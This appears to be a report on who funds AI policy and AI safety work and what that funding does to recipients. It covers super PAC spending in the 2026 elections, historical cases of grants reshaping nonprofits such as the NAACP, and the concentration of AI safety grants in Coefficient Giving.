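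The Gates Foundation's own account of what it learned is mostly about implementation. In 2016 Sue Desmond-Hellmann, then its chief executive, wrote that the foundation had underestimated the resources and support schools would need to put the Common Core into practice, and that it didn't have all the answers. The next year Gates said the foundation would stop funding new initiatives based on teacher ratings. He said it would put $1.7 billion into US schools over five years, much of it for better curricula and for networks of schools that would choose their own solutions to local problems. The networks give schools more say than the earlier programs did, though the foundation still picks the networks. The foundation deserves credit for paying for a long public evaluation that showed its own program had failed, which many donors and governments never do.

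### Fellows in Washington

Congress has few technical experts of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and scientific societies have paid for scientists to spend a year on congressional staffs since 1973. Outside groups had therefore long paid for government advisers when AI became a political issue, but an unusually large share of the money for AI advisers came from one funder.

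In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was supporting fellows through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group. The fellows worked in congressional offices, at think tanks and at agencies including the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Some advised senators who were working on AI rules.

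Critics told Bordelon that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention toward possible future catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. They also worried that proposals to license advanced AI could favor established companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine replied that Horizon was a separate organization and that the funder had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risk, and that the fellows had a range of views.

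If those statements are accurate, they answer the charge that Open Philanthropy was directing the fellows. They don't fully answer the weaker charge that a funder influences what Congress has the capacity to think about by paying for experts on AI rather than, say, experts on nursing homes. Bordelon showed where the fellows worked but did not show that any of them changed a bill. Lawmakers could also decline to host a fellow or ignore a fellow's advice, so this kind of influence is easy to reverse if somebody notices it.

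The fellowships were charity, so they could not legally involve helping anyone win an election. AI companies, investors and employees spent money on the 2026 elections through other channels.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. It advocates light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its committees raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's online tracker, *Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. The effective number of donors, a measure of concentration, is about 3.5, or about 2 if Andreessen and Horowitz count as one.

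Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network and its affiliates had claimed a larger total of more than $140 million. The difference may include pledges that were never paid and money held by Build American AI, an affiliated political nonprofit.

Two former members of Congress set up Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future and support stricter AI rules. Its parent, Public First Action, is a political nonprofit tied to three super PACs. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily. Anthropic restricted both gifts to public education and policy work, so the nonprofit cannot use them to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic,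 2026).

That restriction may matter less than it seems to, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a group has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend $25 million on public education and $15 million on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the group can move $10 million of its other donors' money from education to elections, raising its election spending to $25 million without using any of the company's gift. The gift would also help keep elections from becoming the group's main activity, because $25 million is more than half of the group's original $40 million but less than half of the $60 million it has with the gift.

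Outsiders can't tell whether Public First Action did anything like this. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and most of its donors are secret. By mid-July it had passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its committees also received about $3.2 million from individual Anthropic staff, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

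Anthropic's critics suspect that it wants rules that would help its business. The researcher Molly White told NPR that the contest between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine violators and, if necessary, block a dangerous model. These rules would bind Anthropic too, but they could still help its business, because a large company can often afford to comply with rules that would strain a smaller one.

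Employees of AI companies also organized on their own. By March 2026, Anthropic staff had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Tech workers also back Guardrails Alliance, which raised $11.7 million between a super PAC and a political nonprofit. Brockman cancelled a planned second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw what Leading the Future was doing, because he didn't want candidates to stay silent for fear of a rich opponent.

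Meta's own super PACs have about $65 million but had spent only $1.9 million by June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tally. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. The total includes both Anthropic and OpenAI's backers, although they supported opposite policies. Campaign Legal Center objects that a very small group is funding both sides of the argument while the public's concerns go unheard.

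### What the money bought

The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $13 million to help him. Together, that was roughly 42 percent of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all their primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

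In November the Democrats won control of Congress. The table covers each group's spending on candidates and how it did in the general election.

| Group | Main known backers | Spent on candidates | November results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $37.6 million | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Public First Action, Anthropic staff | $23.3 million by October 22 | Most of its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
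| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers, teachers' unions | Part of the $11.7 million it raised | All five candidates it opposed lost |

In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham than on any other candidate. Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, was called "Data Center Darline" by her opponent. The network spent about $5 million supporting her, but she lost.

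Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $72.3 million in spending by all AI-focused super PACs, $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million on the side of stricter rules. Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future alone is $10 million higher than Gage's for the whole industry side, which would make the two sides nearly even. By either count, the industry did not spend far more than its opponents directly on candidates.

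The election results are poor evidence of what the spending achieved. Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, claimed to have defeated all 11 of their targets, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so there were only ten candidates. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost widely and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. The Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but one race doesn't prove much.

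Polls are also inconclusive. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people cited other issues, such as the cost of living. The clearest results came from local ballot measures on data centers, where people voted directly on the issue, without party labels. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 of these measures.

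Political groups' own win rates are even less informative. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which advertised a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing sure winners still helps a donor, because it earns goodwill with people who will soon write laws.

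A network can also gain influence without winning races, if lawmakers avoid a subject because they fear being its next target. Election results can't measure this influence. The fear probably shrank in November, when candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

The AI fortunes could pay for far more political spending, even if none of the charitable pools goes to politics. The seven founders' pledge leaves them a fifth of their shares, worth about $29 billion at the November 23 price, or more than 350 times what all the AI super PACs spent on candidates in 2026. Leading the Future has said it will return for the 2028 elections, and by then the founders will be free to sell their shares.

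## What large grants do to the nonprofits that receive them

Most of the AI money will reach the public through nonprofits, which hire the scientists, run the clinics and write the policy papers. A large grant pays for that work, but it can also change the nonprofit that receives it.

### How a grant changes its recipient

Suppose a city has a boxing gym, a youth choir and a homework club, and a new foundation offers money for "youth development". *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted 2000) describes three pressures that would make these groups more alike. The pressure is coercive if the foundation requires every applicant to have a strategic plan and report the same statistics, mimetic if groups that don't know how to win a grant copy one that has won, and normative if all three hire managers who learned the same ideas about management in similar degree programs.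 Each group acts sensibly, but the city ends up with less variety. DiMaggio and Powell expected this effect to be stronger where a field depends on a single source of money.

Their account would be wrong about a particular funder if its grantees became no more alike over the years than similar groups without its money. It would also be wrong if the grantees were already alike before the first grant, because the funder might have picked similar groups.

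A grant can pull a group toward whatever the funder will pay for, which is known as mission drift. For example, a choir might learn that a foundation likes mentoring, win a grant and hire two mentors. It needs another mentoring grant the next year to keep them, and rehearsals shrink from two evenings a week to one, though nobody decided that the choir should sing less. Evidence against drift would be that a group still divides its time and money as it did before the grant, or that it had started to change before the funder appeared. A group may also want the change for its own reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell, since a group that needs the money has good reason to say it agrees.

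The third danger is that the funder leaves. If the choir now spends $1 million a year and the foundation pays $600,000 of it, losing the foundation leaves a gap of $50,000 a month. Savings equal to three months of spending would cover the gap for five months, and savings equal to a year of spending would cover it for 20, which is long enough to find other donors or shrink slowly. Foundations call the sudden gap a funding cliff. Foundations would be wrong to worry about it if most nonprofits that lost a main funder replaced the money or shrank to their old size without damaging their original work.

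### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The best-documented argument about mission drift concerns the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading Black civil rights organization of its time. In the early 1920s Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate who had refused an inheritance of about $1 million, agreed to give it to a fund run by left-wing activists. He told its board not to use conditions to control grantees. The Garland Fund's first gifts to the NAACP, about $3,400 in 1922 and 1923, paid for publicity against lynching.

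In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis categorized the subjects in the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence was the most common subject every year until 1931, and then education became the most common. Francis attributes the change mainly to the Garland Fund and calls the process movement capture, in which private funders use their money to shape the agenda of vulnerable organizations.

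Much of her case rests on the sequence of events. In May 1929 the Fund's board stopped accepting applications and began designing its own projects. That year a committee proposed giving the NAACP about $300,000 for lawsuits and related work, including $10,000 to fight lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The 1930 version was a request for $100,000 to challenge segregation in schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, and it left out racial violence. The board approved it by six votes to five. While the committee was drafting the plan, a lawyer on the board scolded the NAACP's Walter White for delay. White asked him to say exactly what he wanted, then sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested", adding that he had "no pride of authorship". It would have been hard for White to refuse, because nobody had given the NAACP as much as $1,000 before the Fund did.

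The legal historian Witt (2022) disagrees in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, had asked the Fund for money to study unequal schools several years before the 1930 plan. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and sat on the Fund's board, helped write the plan and argued that better schools would help Black workers join the labor movement. The Fund had spent most of a decade backing strikes and radical newspapers, with little success. According to Ernst's (2020) blog summary of the debate, *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, Witt thinks NAACP leaders also quietly turned the Fund's money toward plans they already had.

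In 1924, Johnson advised the Fund to put the campaign against lynching first and school funding last, which supports Francis's argument. The letters she cites show convincingly that the funder shaped the 1930 plan, but they are weaker evidence of what the NAACP would have done without it. Lynchings had fallen from 57 in 1922 to 10 in 1929, by the Tuskegee Institute's count, so the board might have turned to other subjects anyway. White also kept lobbying Congress for an anti-lynching law through the 1930s.

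The stock market crash cut the Fund's $100,000 grant to barely $30,000, about 3 percent of what the Fund spent over its life. In 1934 the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, chose to focus on schools because the remaining budget could not cover both schools and transportation. The campaign continued for another 20 years and won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. Its length suggests that NAACP leaders believed in it, but it may also mean that a small grant from the only large donor can set a direction that outlasts the money.

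### Did foundations tame the civil rights movement?

Historians have made similar charges about the 1960s, when much more foundation money was available. Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the Ford Foundation used grants to "tame" the Congress of Racial Equality, moving it from Black power toward Black capitalism. The historian Karen Ferguson, as described in Nonprofit Quarterly, also concludes that Ford tried to neutralize or co-opt radical groups. According to HistPhil (2020), a blog on the history of philanthropy, public and private funders cut back support for grassroots action once communities demanded resources and power, and moved money to more conventional development organizations.

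The sociologist Herbert Haines (1984) tracked the outside income of seven civil rights organizations from 1957 to 1970. Donors gave more to the moderate groups as the militant ones became more prominent, apparently because the moderates looked like better partners. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) concluded that foundation money mostly followed protest instead of starting it, and favored groups with professional staff.

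On this evidence, foundations could make the movement more moderate without changing any group's mission, if the moderate groups grow and the militant ones can't pay their organizers. A study of mission drift only within grantees would miss this.

Large donors don't always take control away from local groups. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the software entrepreneur Tim Gill spent more than $400 million on gay rights and same-sex marriage, much of it at the state level, where local groups kept control.

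### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term future. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, and many grantees came from that movement. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. It also used more than 100 regrantors, but all of them relied on the same fortune.

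On November 10, 2022, the entire staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Grantees who had hired people or signed leases because they were counting on promised grants had to find the money elsewhere or stop the work.

Charities could lose even grants they had already received, because US bankruptcy law can let a failed company's estate recover payments it made in the previous two years. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several effective altruism organizations, agreed to return about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said it would give back $1.25 million.

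The effect of unpaid grants depended on a nonprofit's size and other income. Bankman-Fried's family foundation, a separate body, had paid only $500,000 of the $4 million it promised to The Intercept, a news site, leaving the site with a large budget shortfall. ProPublica, a bigger newsroom with many other donors, kept operating while it was still waiting for about two-thirds of a $5 million grant.

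After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited grantees who had lost funding to apply for help. But much of its money came from Meta shares, which lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022, and it became more selective about grants for long-term causes. Funders that look independent can lose money in the same year because they all depend on investor sentiment about technology. The same could happen to the OpenAI and Anthropic fortunes. FTX's collapse also made AI safety groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

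Information about what happened to the grantees comes mainly from those that made announcements, so small projects that closed quietly are easy to miss. The episode shows that a loss of funding can be sudden and severe, but not how many organizations fail to recover from one.

### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

MacKenzie Scott's fortune comes from Amazon shares, and her gifts had reached $26 billion by January 2026 (Lake, 2026, *MacKenzie Scott is using her $26 billion philanthropy push to rescue organizations*). Most are unrestricted grants, which recipients may spend as they see fit and without a deadline. Her advisers usually research nonprofits without telling them, and a group that doesn't know it is a candidate can't reshape itself to win a grant. Her gifts are therefore a good test of how much harm comes from a grant's size alone.

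The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises donors, studied the recipients for three years. Its final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), draws on a survey of organizations that received gifts between 2020 and early 2024. Of those surveyed, 813, or 43 percent, replied. Their median gift was $5 million, equal to 77 percent of the previous year's budget. The median grant from large foundations in the center's records is $123,000.

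The center also compared recipients' tax filings with those of nonprofits of similar size, field and mix of income. Two years after the gift, recipients had increased their spending by a median of nearly 50 percent, against about 25 percent for the comparison group, and had twice as many months of expenses in reserve. Half the leaders surveyed said fundraising had become easier, and 13 percent said it had become harder. Only 7 percent expected "a lot" of difficulty covering continuing costs once the gift ran out, though another 21 percent expected some. By contrast, 62 percent of foundation leaders named a funding cliff as a main drawback of Scott's approach.

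The survey has several weaknesses. Scott had given the center $10 million, although other donors paid for the study. Organizations that had closed or mishandled their gifts were probably less likely to reply. Recipients also had a reason to sound grateful, since most of Scott's gifts in 2025 went to groups she had funded before, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *MacKenzie Scott's Boldest Year Yet* (2026). Her advisers look for stable finances and experienced leaders, so the results may not apply to weaker groups. The median respondent had a $7 million budget before its gift, while most American nonprofits spend $500,000 or less. Even the 2020 recipients had spent a median of only 60 percent of the money, so few had reached the point where a funding cliff would appear.

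Some supporters have overstated the findings. In the Fortune commentary *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026) urged AI donors to support existing nonprofits and wrote that 90 percent of recipients reported benefits including less staff burnout. Nearly 90 percent did report stronger finances, but only a little over a third of leaders said the gift had reduced their own burnout. Countryman-Quiroz runs the kind of nonprofit the article recommends.

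The economist Walsh (2025) ran a stronger test in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, one that doesn't depend on what leaders say. She matched each of 567 recipients with four financially similar nonprofits and compared how the two groups changed after the gift. The gifts averaged $8.4 million, and within two years the recipients had attracted extra donations worth 64 percent of that, or about $5.4 million. Some of those donations may have come at the expense of other charities.

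The recipients' extra spending over the same period came to 106 percent of the average gift, or about $8.9 million, leaving roughly $4.9 million of the $13.8 million they had gained. Their yearly spending had risen by about $4.2 million, so if the new donations stopped and spending stayed at its new level, the remaining money would last about 14 months. Recipients could still face a funding cliff, but later than either survey or tax data can yet show.

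Walsh found little sign of mission drift. Recipients passed on 26 percent of their new spending as grants to other organizations and individuals, and spent the rest in roughly the same proportions as before. Some had never made grants until then, so Scott's money also increased the number of organizations deciding who gets grants. The share of spending on overhead didn't rise, which counts against the common claim that restricted grants leave charities short of money for offices and administration. Pay rose by 9 percent for the highest-paid employee and 5.8 percent for ordinary staff. Walsh treats the larger raise at the top as a possible misuse of the gift, but higher pay may also have kept good managers from leaving.

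Results were more uneven among public school districts, which have to plan around fixed rules and yearly budgets. Anderson and Roza (2026) found in *Some School Districts Won the MacKenzie Scott Jackpot. What Happened Next?* that outcomes varied widely three years after the gifts, partly because inertia made spending decisions harder.

A gift from a famous donor also influences other funders. In the center's survey, 61 percent of leaders had used Scott's grant as evidence of their credibility. *How do Foundations Help Charities (Beyond Giving them Money)?* (2026) studied a $100 million competition in which the sponsoring foundation offered publicity, introductions and advice to some of the losers. That help brought them more than $40 million in later income, and smaller charities benefited substantially.

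### Members and clients

Almost all of this evidence concerns organizations that serve clients or argue for a cause with donors' money. In *On Being Nonprofit*, the philanthropy scholar Peter Frumkin uses broader categories. Instrumental organizations exist to produce a result, such as meals or job training, while expressive ones exist largely because people value belonging to them or acting on their beliefs through them. He also separates groups that grow out of public demand from those that grow out of what founders, volunteers and donors want to supply.

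| | Demand | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Service delivery, such as a food pantry | Social entrepreneurship, such as a startup charity |
| Expressive | Civic and political engagement, such as a neighborhood association | Values and faith, such as a congregation |

*Silicon Valley Can't See Half the Social Sector* (Lewis 2026) argues that AI donors see only the half of the sector that provides services. Jason Lewis, who teaches nonprofit management, was responding to Nan Ransohoff, who forecast a wave of AI giving and called for new philanthropic startups. Lewis regards these startups as service organizations with bigger budgets, in the part of the sector that is already overbuilt. Frumkin uses the term "vendorism" for the danger that service groups relying on outside money will lose their independence, chase scale and come to resemble one another, much as DiMaggio and Powell would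 predict. Lewis thinks this also explains why nonprofits struggled to resist recent federal funding cuts, since they had clients and revenue but few members who would fight for them.

Scott's recipients partly fit this pattern. When the center asked respondents to name all their main areas of work, 44 percent chose human services, 4 percent membership benefit and 1 percent religion. But 45 percent chose social justice, and 30 percent described themselves as advocacy organizations, so a large donor can reach at least the political part of the bottom row.

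AI donors shouldn't necessarily fund lodges and churches. Lewis says that members have always paid for such groups, and he cites the writer Michael Lind's argument that the rich can't fund organizations whose purpose is to check the rich. American religion supports this view, since it receives nearly a quarter of all charitable giving, more than any other cause, and most of that comes from congregants. On this view, donors who overlook membership groups do them no harm and may even protect their independence.

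Members can give only so much, especially when they are poor. Before the Garland Fund began supporting it, the NAACP relied mainly on its members' money and chose its own priorities. It wanted between $25,000 and $50,000 for legal defense in 1923, but by 1924 its legal defense fund held $1,068.

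## Who funds AI safety and what that has favored

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes technical research, testing and policy. Like the NAACP's legal campaign, the field has had one donor much larger than the rest as it has grown. In 2025, about 70 percent of its publicly traceable philanthropic funding came through Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

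### From a student project to a billion dollars a year

Coefficient grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna started in 2011. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient's staff find and investigate the grants, and the couple can decline to fund any of them.

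Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding AI work in 2015. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI's risks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). So few people worked on AI safety that Open Philanthropy mostly paid to train newcomers and start research centers. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer program that some students were running as a side project, with five fellows in its first cohort. The program, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time and says that over 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). By 2025 a newcomer could take an online course from BlueDot Impact, train at MATS and get a job at the laboratory Redwood Research,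 all of them Coefficient grantees.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives two main reasons for growing so quickly. Staff now think that AI powerful enough to transform society may be only a few years away. They also expect new donors soon, and want organizations to be big enough by then to use the money well.

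AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it directed over $1 billion to all of them in 2025 and is on track for $2 billion in 2026. It has reorganized its work into single-subject funds that other donors can join. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million in 2025, roughly a fifth of the total and more than twice as much as the year before. Global health has attracted more than $300 million of this outside money over the last few years.

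### Counting the money

No public body adds up spending on AI safety. The most detailed recent list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund updates from public statements, grant databases and private conversations. The table uses the bulletin's figures for November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
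| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's guess |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target that Longview has since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its upper limit for all causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Its own plan; over $60 million raised by August |
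| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants already recommended |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Mixed |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply 54 percent in 2026. If each funder counts as one decider, the effective number of deciders rises from 1.8 to 3.0. But much of that increase comes from funding targets. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by November. Without the foundation's $250 million, the effective number for 2026 is 2.4.

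The 2025 figure for Coefficient is also rough. Manifund added up two funds in Coefficient's public database, and one of them, worth $85 million, covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. The database also leaves out some large AI grants. With Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, its 2025 share falls only from 72 to 69 percent.

Some money appears in the table twice, and there are fewer donors than rows. Coefficient, for example, gave $25.6 million to BlueDot, which now makes grants itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute only the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons, a new program that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

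Estimates for earlier years are much less certain. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending in 2017 at about $9 million. One chart of grants by the main funds shows an average rise of $13 million a year between 2014 and 2024, which would put 2024 at roughly $130 million, less than Coefficient alone now reports. The published figures for Coefficient, Tallinn's fund, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund add up to about $240 million. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient provided about 70 percent of the $240 million total for 2024, but only a quarter to a third of the broader estimate. Its own staff, who presumably know the field best, still described its share as concentrated.

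All of these totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could easily exceed the philanthropy. They also leave out most of what companies give to outsiders. Nvidia promised computing that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The leading labs' joint AI Safety Fund, which started in 2023 with a little over $10 million, appears to be winding down.

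Governments also fund AI safety. Britain put an initial £100 million in 2023 into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project has pooled over £27 million for outside research from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year of work. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, would pay for more than 100 of those awards.

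### Why Coefficient thinks its share is too large

In October 2025, Coefficient argued for more funders in AI safety. It said that the field's philanthropy was concentrated in its own hands and that other funders could "correct our blind spots and make new bets". It admitted that it had been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more productive, and said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small independent fund, had moved first.

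Some good projects also fall outside what Good Ventures will support. The article's example is conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Policy groups need suitable donors as well as enough money, because a European think tank with a single American funder may look like that funder's mouthpiece.

Many grantees want no single source to supply most of their budget. If a group caps Good Ventures at half of its budget and has raised $2 million elsewhere, it can accept at most $2 million from Good Ventures. Another $1 from a new donor then lets it accept another $1 from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving says that, partly for this reason, it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI safety dollar. Coefficient has an interest in attracting these donors, but the effect of the cap doesn't depend on its estimate.

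New funders would add less variety if they hired the same people, and staff do move between funders. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient and Michael Belinsky from Schmidt Sciences. Joe Carlsmith, who led a Coefficient team that studied how soon and how dangerous advanced AI might be, left for Anthropic in late 2025 (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, also works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

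### What grew

In 2025 Coefficient made over 200 grants and spent $157 million on technical safety research, up from $46 million the year before. It published a list of research directions it wanted and invited applications. Much of the money went to experiments on existing models rather than to theory. Redwood Research, for instance, works on AI control, which means designing safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get around them. Coefficient gave it $36.6 million in November 2025 and has since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Other grants paid for Cybench and LAB-Bench, which test whether models could help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology. Developers and government institutes now use these tests before model releases.

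The largest commitment of 2026 is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. Coefficient has also made decisions faster. It took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for his institute, which will bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

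Some of this growth had causes other than funders' preferences. Experiments on deceptive models were hard to run before models could deceive, so control research would probably have grown anyway. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which catalogs 323 events in the field since 2005, describes new lines of research opening throughout that period. A handful joined the mainstream and several faded. The catalog can't show which of the faded lines would have survived with another funder.

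In policy, Coefficient paid for Washington fellowships and for work at think tanks such as RAND on protecting AI models from theft and building enforcement mechanisms into chips. Tallinn's priorities are more restrictive and include speed limits on AI development, certificates for data centers, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. His fund gave $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the recipients based on their websites and found that 86 percent of the money went to AI. Coefficient's AI budget was about ten times as large, so its approach to policy had far more money behind it.

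### Who missed out

In late 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* listed funding gaps that included more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to seem under American influence. The list also included political campaigns, which foundations can't legally support, and most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would behave. Open Philanthropy had judged that most of this work fell below its standard.

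Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reported. But a funder that thought street protest ineffective would also have turned her down, so the refusal alone doesn't show the motive. Moskovitz has tentatively offered about $5 million to Lightcone Commons, where the 15 evaluators who recommend grants include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who share Elmore's goal of a halt and want it to be international. That is about half a percent of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026.

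Researchers on AI ethics, who study harms such as biased decisions and surveillance, complain more about being outspent than about having applications rejected. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that money from effective altruists had drawn students and attention toward speculative dangers and away from people whom AI was already harming. Philanthropists have also funded AI ethics. By 2017 the Omidyar Network, the Knight and Hewlett foundations and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had put $26 million into an AI ethics program at Harvard and MIT, nearly three times the estimated total spending on AI safety that year. If the 2026 forecast holds, AI safety funding will have grown about 200-fold since then.

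Funders mostly blame the gaps on a shortage of people. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, an appeal from Coefficient, says that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* adds that finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications, and that Coefficient closed its open call for technical research to free up that time. Both explanations are plausible, but critics dispute funders' judgments about which applications are promising. Closing the open call also made it harder for people Coefficient hadn't thought of to apply.

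### The feared loop

Critics also worry about what will happen when AI company staff become major donors. Staff who got rich from their employer's shares would give some of the money to groups that test its models. Those groups would come to depend on the share price, and would go easier on the company without being asked.

Anthropic's staff are rich on paper, though most can't sell or transfer their shares before spring 2027. It is less certain that they will give to evaluators. Karnofsky has written that employees, many of whom belong socially to the AI safety community, "could be a major source of donations" for possible outside reviewers. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI labs combined, but they were under 1 percent of the company's staff.

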